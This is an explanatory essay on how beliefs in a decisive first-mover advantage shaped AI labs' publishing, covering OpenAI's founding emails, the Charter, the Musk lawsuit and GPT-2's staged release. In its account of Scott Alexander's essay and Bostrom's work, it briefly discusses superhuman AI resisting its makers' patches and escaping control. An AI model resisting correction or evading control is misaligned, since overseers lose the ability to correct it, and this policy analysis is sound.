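# How beliefs about a decisive first-mover advantage have shaped what AI labs publish

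## What a decisive lead means and why it bears on publishing

Frontier labs are the developers whose artificial intelligence (AI) models rank among the most capable at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all been frontier labs in the 2020s. They grew out of a research culture in which companies published much of what they found. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), described how researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the source code. Competitors built on these papers. OpenAI's GPT models, for instance, use the transformer, a neural-network design that a Google team published in 2017.

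The leading labs now withhold many details about their best models. Meta issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and Google was late with the one for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The article also reports that developers' average score on a 100-point disclosure index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers changed the criteria and added four companies in between.

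Commercial secrecy or fear of misuse could explain this retreat. Another possible explanation is that lab leaders expect the first developer of very advanced AI to gain an advantage so large and lasting that even slight help to a rival is a mistake. How far that expectation has shaped what labs publish depends first on what exactly they expect.

### Three claims about being first

"First-mover advantage" can mean any benefit of arriving first, so claims about it vary widely in strength. The weakest is that the first lab earns more money for a while. Bostrom pointed out that rivals need time to copy an idea even when its inventor explains it freely, which gives the inventor a short effective monopoly. The inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining company with a new way of reaching difficult ore profits from its own deposits even if other miners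 use the same technique. A lab that sees its position this way can publish a good deal and still profit.

A stronger claim is that the market will have one lasting winner. On this view, the best model brings in the revenue and investment that pay for the next one, so the leader's advantage grows. In a pitch deck cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

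The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats the difference between these two claims as a matter of degree. In Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much timing matters. When κ is 0, every lab has the same chance of winning, and when κ is very high, the first lab to arrive almost always wins. In between, arriving first helps but doesn't guarantee the prize, for example because customers can switch to a later model. Gan's baseline value of 0.075 a month gives a lab one year ahead of two level rivals a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with one third if all three were level. That value comes from fitting the model to an assumed speed of racing, so it illustrates the middle ground and does not measure the real market.

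The strongest claim about a decisive lead is that it would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other superiority "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). The holder of such an advantage would not have to answer to courts, tax authorities and armies, as even a company with nine tenths of a market does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asserted in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage."

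A winner-take-all belief is the belief that the first developer of very advanced AI will capture most of the gain or power, and keep it. It can rest on expecting a lasting market winner or a decisive strategic advantage. Expecting the first developer to earn good profits for a few years does not count as a winner-take-all belief.

### Hard takeoff

Most arguments for a decisive strategic advantage rely on hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability that leaves rivals no time to catch up. In Amadori and colleagues' account, AI systems take over AI research, so the supply of human experts no longer limits progress, and each improvement speeds up the next. The leading lab has better automated researchers, so it moves faster, and a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader finally turns that lead into weapons, cyber operations and industrial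 output that its opponents cannot match.

The same lead in time gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another. If both labs' capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the other lab's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable.

In a comment on *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post by KatjaGrace, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such changes. He was doubtful because, by his estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget could raise its productivity 10,000-fold and still account for only a modest fraction of world output.

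Researchers disagree about whether such a takeoff will happen. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes one in which years of progress happen in months or less, and finds preliminary evidence that software improvements alone could cause it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also presents the opposing view, that superintelligence might arrive a decade or more after AI can fully automate research, because algorithmic progress meets diminishing returns or because hardware and data hold it back. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if the technology spread as gradually as that of the Industrial Revolution.

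Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question a different step. They divide AI progress into capability levels and doubt that reaching any single level gives a lab dominance over a rival one level below. Dominance may require being at level 30 when the rival is at level 15, and a lead that large is hard to keep. Competitors can catch up by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and well-resourced states can steal a model. If a decisive lead requires a long head start, a lab that wants one has more reason to protect its head start by not publishing its methods. But withholding methods does little for a lab that cannot prevent the theft of its finished model.

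### Four things a lab can share

Bostrom called openness "not a binary variable", and a lab can share some of its work while withholding the rest. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Four aspects matter most for frontier models.

A research paper explains an idea that rivals can apply to their own models. Technical disclosure goes further and describes how a lab built a specific model, including its architecture, size, data, computing power and training method. These details let a rival skip many failed experiments. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them has the working model, though not necessarily the knowledge to build its successor. A lab can also offer access to a model through its own servers and keep everything else private (API-only access). Customers then see only the model's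 outputs, but a rival can still use those outputs to train its own model (distillation).

A company can release open models without being transparent. Stanford HAI calls a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. By those definitions, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have released open models but have been quite opaque. A lab can also withhold access to a model and keep it for internal deployment, meaning its own use before or instead of release. Safety is one reason to do so. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported such fears among staff at both companies.

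### When it pays to withhold

A simple rule connects beliefs about the prize to decisions about publishing. Let B be what a lab gains by publishing a piece of work, Δp the resulting rise in its rivals' combined chance of winning, and V the value of the prize to the lab. The lab should withhold if

Δp × V > B.

Bostrom listed several ways a lab benefits from publishing. Researchers like to publish and build reputations, so an open lab recruits more easily, especially among talented young people who want to make a name for themselves. Managers can measure in-house work against outside standards. The lab gains prestige, and outsiders may improve on what it released.

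Whether a lab publishes a paper can depend on how much it believes is at stake. Suppose a paper is worth $10 million to the lab but raises a rival's chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points. If the lab believes the prize is worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $1 million and it publishes. If it believes the prize is worth $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion, a hundred times the benefit, and it withholds the same paper. The decision switches at a prize of $10 billion. At $1 trillion, the paper would be worth publishing only if it raised the rival's chance by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

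Δp is also uncertain, but Gan's formula gives a rough sense of its size. Among three evenly matched labs, at the baseline κ, a paper that saved both rivals a month would cut the publisher's chance from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. The 0.1-point drop in the example corresponds to saving them roughly two days. A minor paper might plausibly help them that little, while a major training method could save them far more time.

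*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how much of a follower's progress comes from its own research and how much from diffusion, as the leader's advances reach it. If the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, diffusion must at first contribute 3.9 times as much as the follower's own work. With a starting lead of four months the ratio is 15.8, and with eight months it is 1.4. Because the inputs are assumptions and the ratio varies so widely with them, the model is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Papers are also only one channel of diffusion, alongside distillation, theft and staff who change employers.

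The rule describes a lab that decides alone. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so some of the contest remains and labs still have a reason to withhold findings.

### Why the belief can point either way

The rule also assumes that a lab minds losing to every rival equally, but many people who believe the winner will take everything do not. Suppose a lab has a 5 percent chance of winning, the leader has 80 percent, and a scattered field shares the remaining 15. Publishing would lower the leader's chance to 70 percent, raise the field's to 26 and lower the lab's own to 4. If the lab cares only about its own victory, it will not publish. If it is just as convinced that the winner will take everything but mainly fears the leader's monopoly,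 it will publish, because it gives up one point to reduce that danger by ten. OpenAI's founders gave this second kind of reason for openness in 2015.

Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI, but saw the tighter race that follows as a drawback. If making a system safe takes six months after everything else is finished, a leader with close competitors may have to choose between doing that work and keeping its lead. Someone who fears monopoly may therefore still favour secrecy for safety reasons.

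While very advanced AI is far off, a lab can publish its ideas and give up little of its advantage, because most of them will have spread by the final stage anyway. It can then stop publishing later. Years of free publication therefore do not show that a lab did not believe in a decisive lead. Bostrom noted that openness a lab can reverse is not a credible promise to share the eventual gains.

Each motive nevertheless leads one to expect a somewhat different pattern.

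| Motive | What labs withhold | When | Which labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all belief | Methods that speed up the next model, even those with no use in a product; the models best at AI research | Increasingly as very advanced AI seems near, whatever current sales are | Labs that expect to win; those that fear a leader may publish |
| Commerce | Methods and data behind products that sell | Once there is revenue to protect, and until rivals have caught up | Sellers of model access; firms that earn their money elsewhere can release weights |
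| Safety | Weights, access and details that would help someone do harm, but not safety findings | After signs of danger, and until safeguards exist | Any lab with a dangerous model, whether leading or trailing |

Much of what labs do fits several rows. When a company with a large product business keeps a training method to itself, either commercial interest or belief in a winner-take-all outcome could explain it. The two are easier to tell apart when the method has no product use, or when a lab gives up revenue to keep a model in-house.

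Researchers' own expectations show the same overlap. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Competitive advantage came up as a reason in 12 transcripts, but that could describe an ordinary business as well as a contender for world power. Security and the wish to stop capabilities from spreading came up in 6. A reason missing from the table came up in 10: computing power is scarce, and a lab may get more from using it for research than from serving customers. The main counterargument, that labs need revenue and investors' confidence, also came up in 10 transcripts, and one startup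 founder said, "Holding a model back is expensive." These are forecasts by a small group, 25 of the 182 people invited, and they concern access to models more than papers.

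## Openness as a defence against a single winner, 2014–2017

OpenAI's founders feared that one company would build very advanced AI first and then control it. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, a London lab that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Their fear of a single winner led OpenAI's founders to create a rival lab and promise to publish and share its work.

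Much of the OpenAI founders' correspondence is now public because one of them, Elon Musk, later sued the others, and OpenAI posted further emails in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges these messages by date, starting in May 2015.

### The founders' case

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. At this point he was concerned with who would develop AI first, and he did not mention publishing research.

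A month later, on June 24, Altman proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't." He described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", a distributed future that seemed safest to him. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the best use was unclear. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk replied, "Agree on all." In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

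The founders sounded less guarded in public. Musk's draft of the launch announcement, dated December 8, promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible" so that its power would not become too concentrated. Altman's revision said that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few." When OpenAI launched on December 11, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which became the best-known objection to the plan, quotes the interview at length.

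When Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the few who are not, and that many AIs would probably stop an occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought it would be much worse if Dr. Evil got hold of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. This defence works only if the many AIs are roughly as capable as the one they have to restrain, and publishing was supposed to keep them level. Fortune (2025) similarly reports that the founders wanted to keep DeepMind from reaching AGI first, and to open-source the technology so that no one company could control it.

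Openness also helped OpenAI to hire. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Greg Brockman, another founder, thought the best way to become a leading research institution was to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely and talked about humanity winning rather than any one company. OpenAI could not attract researchers by matching its rivals' pay. By February 2016 it was offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, while one person it wanted to hire was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. Because OpenAI had much to gain from publishing and, as a newcomer, no lead to lose, a lab in its position might have made the same choice without any fear of monopoly.

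### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published his essay six days after the launch. He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between two builders. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test a system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and wins any fair race because testing takes time. Alexander had hoped that Dr. Good would have an advantage because the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good's team. Open publication removes that advantage and lets the most careless builder in the world set the pace for everyone. Dr. Good's team works out the principles but builds nothing until it has done the safety work, while Dr. Amoral downloads the results, skips the tests and switches the machine on.

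How much harm openness does depends on whether a hard takeoff is likely. Alexander argued from evolution that it might be. He wrote that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. If the hard part of building intelligence lies well below the human level, a lab with an AI as clever as a cow might reach and pass human level just by simulating more neurons. Giving everyone an AI would then protect nobody, because an AI that no person controlled would follow too soon after the first useful one. The analogy makes a sudden jump conceivable, but it can't be used to estimate how fast engineers would make one.

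Alexander also assumed that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. Computers do what programmers tell them, which is often different from what the programmers meant. Google can patch Google Maps when it directs drivers off a cliff, but a system more capable than its makers might resist the patch, and tests on a system as intelligent as a cow would reveal little about how a superhuman one would behave. A careful builder would therefore need to stop and test at an early stage, but would risk being overtaken if a careless builder already had the same plans.

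Alexander then questioned the danger that openness was meant to prevent. He argued that if AI improves slowly, existing institutions can handle a would-be monopolist. People once feared that Microsoft would abuse its dominance, but the government threatened to break it up and competitors overtook it. A company could overpower a government only if its AI advanced too fast for the government to notice and respond. Openness would also fail in such a fast takeoff, he argued. If nobody can control the AI, it does not matter how many people own a copy, and if people can control it, publishing also gives it to malicious users, such as his hypothetical "Dr. Evil".

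To resist this argument, the founders had to assume that progress would be fast enough for one company to dominate if it kept its methods secret, yet slow enough for others to keep up if they had those methods. This could happen if, for example, the leader owed its position to a few hidden techniques. Alexander gave this possibility little weight, partly because of his values. He preferred constitutional government to rule by Google, but he considered a human monopoly far less serious than human extinction. Someone who considers a permanent dictatorship nearly as bad as extinction would accept more risk to avoid it.

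Other writers attacked or defended openness on different grounds. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would depend on the scale of computing resources, and he doubted a fast takeoff. He wanted public opinion to turn against "secret, large-scale AI projects." If computing power is the main obstacle, a careless individual who downloads a paper poses little threat, though a careless corporation still does. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming its close competitor, and that OpenAI's shared results would help create more competitors, who might care less about safety. Krakovna noted in August 2016 that AI safety researchers disagreed with one another, and that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

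### "Totally OK to not share the science"

The objection reached OpenAI's founders through their main rival, DeepMind. On January 2, 2016, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote to Musk about the interviews in which OpenAI's founders had praised open-source AI. He said that openness was no "panacea" for the safety problem and that the approach might be "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. OpenAI's published version of the thread concealed the sender's name, but a court exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him. Hassabis had mixed interests, because OpenAI's promise of openness was winning it attention and staff, but DeepMind could also read whatever OpenAI published.

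Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the former Google researcher who led OpenAI's technical work. Sutskever replied within the hour. He fairly summarised Alexander's worry that, if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that it would therefore make sense to become less open as AI came closer. The "Open" in OpenAI, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short term and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, copying in Altman and Brockman.

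Sutskever's reason for eventual secrecy was the danger of a reckless builder. He did not propose protecting OpenAI's lead, and it had none in January 2016. He was restating the essay's conditions and did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was. Still, a lab hoping to win a decisive race would adopt the same policy, publishing while that attracts staff and stopping as the final stage approaches. Later secrecy at OpenAI could therefore follow from either motive, and the motive could not be inferred from timing alone.

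The founders soon expressed some of this reservation outside their private circle. In March 2016 a fact checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman sent Musk a proposed answer, which Musk approved. Brockman wrote that giving research away seemed the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". OpenAI would, however, give away "all the benefits" of its research. This promise was narrower than Altman's earlier statement to Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, because a lab can share benefits by selling cheap access or donating profits without publishing its methods.

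### Why openness can help early and hurt late

Bostrom examined the dispute in his paper on openness, which circulated as a technical report in 2016 and was published in a journal a year later. He thanked Hassabis and DeepMind's other two founders for their comments. He separated the control problem, how to build AI that does what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to get the people who hold such AI to use it for the common good. OpenAI's founders had based their case for openness on the political problem, while Alexander worried mostly about control.

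Bostrom favoured almost any increase in openness in the near term. Any number of people can use an algorithm without using it up, so publishing it spreads existing techniques at very little cost. He expected the extra benefit to be small, because researchers already published so much. A lab that unilaterally shared more of its basic research would probably also speed up progress a little, and he thought faster progress would do more good than harm in the near term. For example, road accidents were killing about 1.2 million people a year, and self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of those deaths.

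Near the end of a race, however, sharing algorithms brings more developers to the front together, because only computing power and data still separate them. A leader with close rivals has no time to pause for safety work and may be unable to use safety measures that make its system worse. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a long lead could choose it without being overtaken. Having more developers at the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. If each developer independently had a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 19 percent with two developers and 65 percent with ten.

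Bostrom was also unconvinced by Altman's claim to Levy that many AIs would keep one another in check. Openness makes developers more likely to copy the same published design, and their systems may then all share the same flaw. He added that having many competing humans had done little to protect other hominid species. He judged that a tighter race does more harm than good if the main aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though it makes a monopoly less likely, but he found it easier to defend if the priority is people alive today, because it raises the chance that many of them share in the benefits.

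Sutskever's plan of January 2016 matches the timing that Bostrom thought had the smallest drawbacks, but it has the weakness he saw in any openness that a lab can reverse. If OpenAI's founders had wanted their openness to reassure DeepMind, they would have needed an arrangement they could not undo. Bostrom suggested cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures and pledges of collaboration, which give competitors a stake in one another's success. He also favoured openness about safety techniques almost without qualification, so a lab could keep its capabilities research private and still publish its safety work.

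### Who gains from shared ideas

Bostrom included a small model of how secrecy affects large and small groups. Suppose AI requires k separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r a year. After y years, a lone researcher has found a particular idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and a group of n researchers has found it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). If neither shares ideas with the other, the group is (q/p)^k times as likely as the individual to have all k ideas.

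If an individual has a 1 percent chance of finding each idea, a group of ten has a 9.6 percent chance. If three ideas are needed and nobody publishes, the group is about 870 times as likely as the individual to find all three. If two of the three are already public, the group is only 9.6 times as likely to find the last. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it explains why a small lab would want an open field. On launch day Musk told OpenAI's staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". But the gain comes from other labs' publications, and a small lab that publishes alone gives its ideas to larger rivals and may receive nothing in return.

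Openness also helps small labs less if computing power matters more than ideas, because the companies with the most machines then gain the most from shared algorithms. Sutskever moved toward that view. In February 2016 he told Musk that AI was out of reach because "we lack key ideas", which came from top people, and that large computer clusters mattered less. In June 2017 he wrote that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he said OpenAI had 600 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, and estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs, had around 100,000.

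Because of that gap, Google could use an idea from OpenAI at a scale that OpenAI could not approach. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, pressed this point on Musk in early 2018. In 2017, Sutskever had proposed that OpenAI raise large sums of money and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", but he had not drawn the same conclusion about publishing. The founders still wanted to prevent a single winner, but they now planned to gain an overwhelming advantage themselves.

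### China and the "AGI dictatorship"

In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," and called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and outlined a path from a research nonprofit to a for-profit company with its own hardware, and eventually to a government project.

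In the heading above this exchange, OpenAI (2024) wrote that Musk and the others had agreed on a for-profit. Musk also worried in the exchange that a rival state would take OpenAI's work, which is a natural reason for secrecy. But neither he nor Brockman mentioned publishing less in the released text, and part of Brockman's reply is redacted.

By September the founders feared one another too. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control of the planned company. On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship." They said that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they did not trust this because he had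 shown during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him.

This email is the clearest statement of a winner-take-all belief in the early correspondence. Sutskever and Brockman assumed that whoever controlled the first AGI might rule, and they thought the danger serious enough to risk the partnership over. They asked for control to be divided within the company, through ownership and board seats, but did not ask anyone to publish anything. Two years earlier, in 2015, the founders had offered openness as the protection against the same danger.

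### What private emails can prove

The emails show that Sutskever proposed eventual secrecy, and Musk agreed, when OpenAI was less than a month old and had no product to protect. OpenAI therefore did not invent this reasoning years later to justify a commercial decision. The emails also show that the founders talked about a dominant first developer among themselves, not only to the press.

The emails are weaker evidence of each person's motives. Altman was writing to a potential funder who already feared Google, and had reason to stress that fear. Sutskever and Brockman wrote about dictatorship during a dispute over control of the company. Musk's "Yup" shows that he accepted a short message on a Saturday morning, but it is weak evidence that he held a considered policy. Lawyers and litigants also chose which messages to release, and OpenAI titled its December 2024 set *Elon Musk wanted an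 OpenAI for-profit*. Calls and meetings left no comparable record. Above all, a 2016 email predicting secrecy cannot show why the company withheld a particular model years later, when it had investors, customers and different staff.

### The lawsuit

Musk's 2024 lawsuit could have settled whether the founders had bound themselves to openness. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), he maintained that the $38 million he had given OpenAI was conditional on its being open source and remaining a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear but sent the case to trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she had earlier called the basic question of whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up".

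At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came with no conditions. Altman testified that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was that no one person should control AGI (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). His testimony matches his 2015 emails, though he gave it as a defendant.

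On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. According to the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) examined, the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, so the verdict left open whether OpenAI had ever owed him openness. The January 2016 exchange would have been awkward evidence for his side, since he had agreed in writing that the company need not share its science.

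## The first withheld models, 2018–2020

OpenAI's founders had agreed in 2016 that they could stop sharing their science as AGI came closer. Two years later, Andrej Karpathy warned that sharing it might already be doing harm. On January 31, 2018, he sent Musk a chart of submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which showed 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. Musk then told OpenAI's leaders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and asked Karpathy what he thought made sense. Karpathy and Brockman each sent Musk a long answer that night, and both are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

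### Publishing for a larger rival

Karpathy strongly suspected that AGI would require enormous computing power, and thought that computing power alone might even be enough. He wrote that core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s and that competitors could copy almost any published advance immediately, though few had the scale to make it matter. In 2016, DeepMind spent about $250 million, not counting computing, and its parent company earned about $20 billion. If OpenAI could not compete at that scale but kept working in the open, he wrote, it might be "making things worse and helping them out 'for free'".

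The founders had wanted openness partly to stop Google from pulling ahead. Karpathy reasoned that openness instead helped Google, because Google could do more with each paper than a smaller lab could. So someone who wanted to publish in 2015 because they feared a single winner could want to stop in 2018 for the same reason.

Karpathy may have overestimated how much OpenAI's publications helped Google. By his own count, Google already produced about a third of all AI research, so papers from a much smaller lab may have added little to what it knew. He wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow", so that sales of self-driving cars would pay for research, but he did not recommend secrecy. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, called it "exactly right", and added that even with Tesla, the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small.

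Brockman was answering Musk rather than Karpathy and, according to the printed times, wrote about an hour before Karpathy did. He called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should provide a public good to researchers and keep "the other actors honest and open via leading by example". He was the strongest defender of openness in this exchange, but he did not make papers a priority. He explained that OpenAI did not measure itself by conference acceptances because "We don't encourage paper writing." His plan for the next three years consisted of custom hardware, a massive data centre, and a software team that would develop algorithms, give public demonstrations and work on safety.

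### The Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and make it more important to share safety, policy and standards research. Altman had sent Musk a draft with the same sentence on April 2, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine."

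The Charter gives only two reasons for publishing less, safety and security, and defines neither. "Security" could cover misuse by criminals, theft of a model, or use of the research by a hostile state, which Musk had worried about in 2017. The Charter does not mention revenue or competitors as reasons to publish less.

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left too little time for safety work. Anyone who accepts both statements has a safety reason to protect a lead, since a lab that is well ahead has time to stop and test. Withholding methods would help preserve that lead. The Charter does not make this argument, but a reader could still count it among the "safety concerns".

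OpenAI also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to AGI first, provided the project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. A lab that believed the winner would take everything might still make this promise if it cared more about who won than about winning itself. The promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values. OpenAI would also need to know how close the rival was to AGI, which becomes harder as labs disclose less.

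The promise may have lost much of its force within fifteen months. According to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and later head of Anthropic, had argued for the clause and made it his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. OpenAI issued new principles in 2026, which omit the promise, according to Demystify's unsigned article *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*.

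Later in April 2018, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, passed on news from Altman about the lab's software for the video game Dota. It had improved so sharply that people inside the lab worried AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, ten months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI applied the Charter's sentence on publishing to a model. *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a transformer trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI released a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

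OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It quoted the Charter's prediction about publishing, called its decision to withhold the model an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give others time to discuss the consequences.

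Publishing the paper but withholding the weights, data and code hindered spammers much more than competitors. A well-equipped lab could read the paper, collect its own web pages and train a similar model, though the missing data and code would have slowed it somewhat. Anyone without the money or skill to do that had to wait for the weights. A lab mainly concerned with its lead would have had more reason to withhold the paper, because the most useful finding for a rival was that a model ten times larger than its predecessor, trained on ten times as much text, could attempt many tasks without specific training.

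In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, and it published the full model in November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters released | Share of full model | Also released |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, text-generation code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of output from all four sizes, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Model legal agreement for sharing with researchers, first version of a report |
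| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2 text, updated report |

While OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, it gave researchers at four institutions early access to larger versions. Its standard agreement required them to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and to get its approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. This gave OpenAI some control over research about its own product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, because auditors may otherwise fear losing it if they share unflattering results.

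### What nine months of delay revealed

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described how OpenAI and its partners monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate groups. They found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse of GPT-2 and only a few explicit plans to misuse it. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. The team concluded that unskilled and moderately skilled attackers posed a less immediate threat than it had first thought.

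Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing and obtained consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model about 95 percent of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in its August update that a usable system would probably need 99.9 percent or more. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI was more willing to publish the full model because its score was only slightly higher than that of the 774-million version, which was already public.

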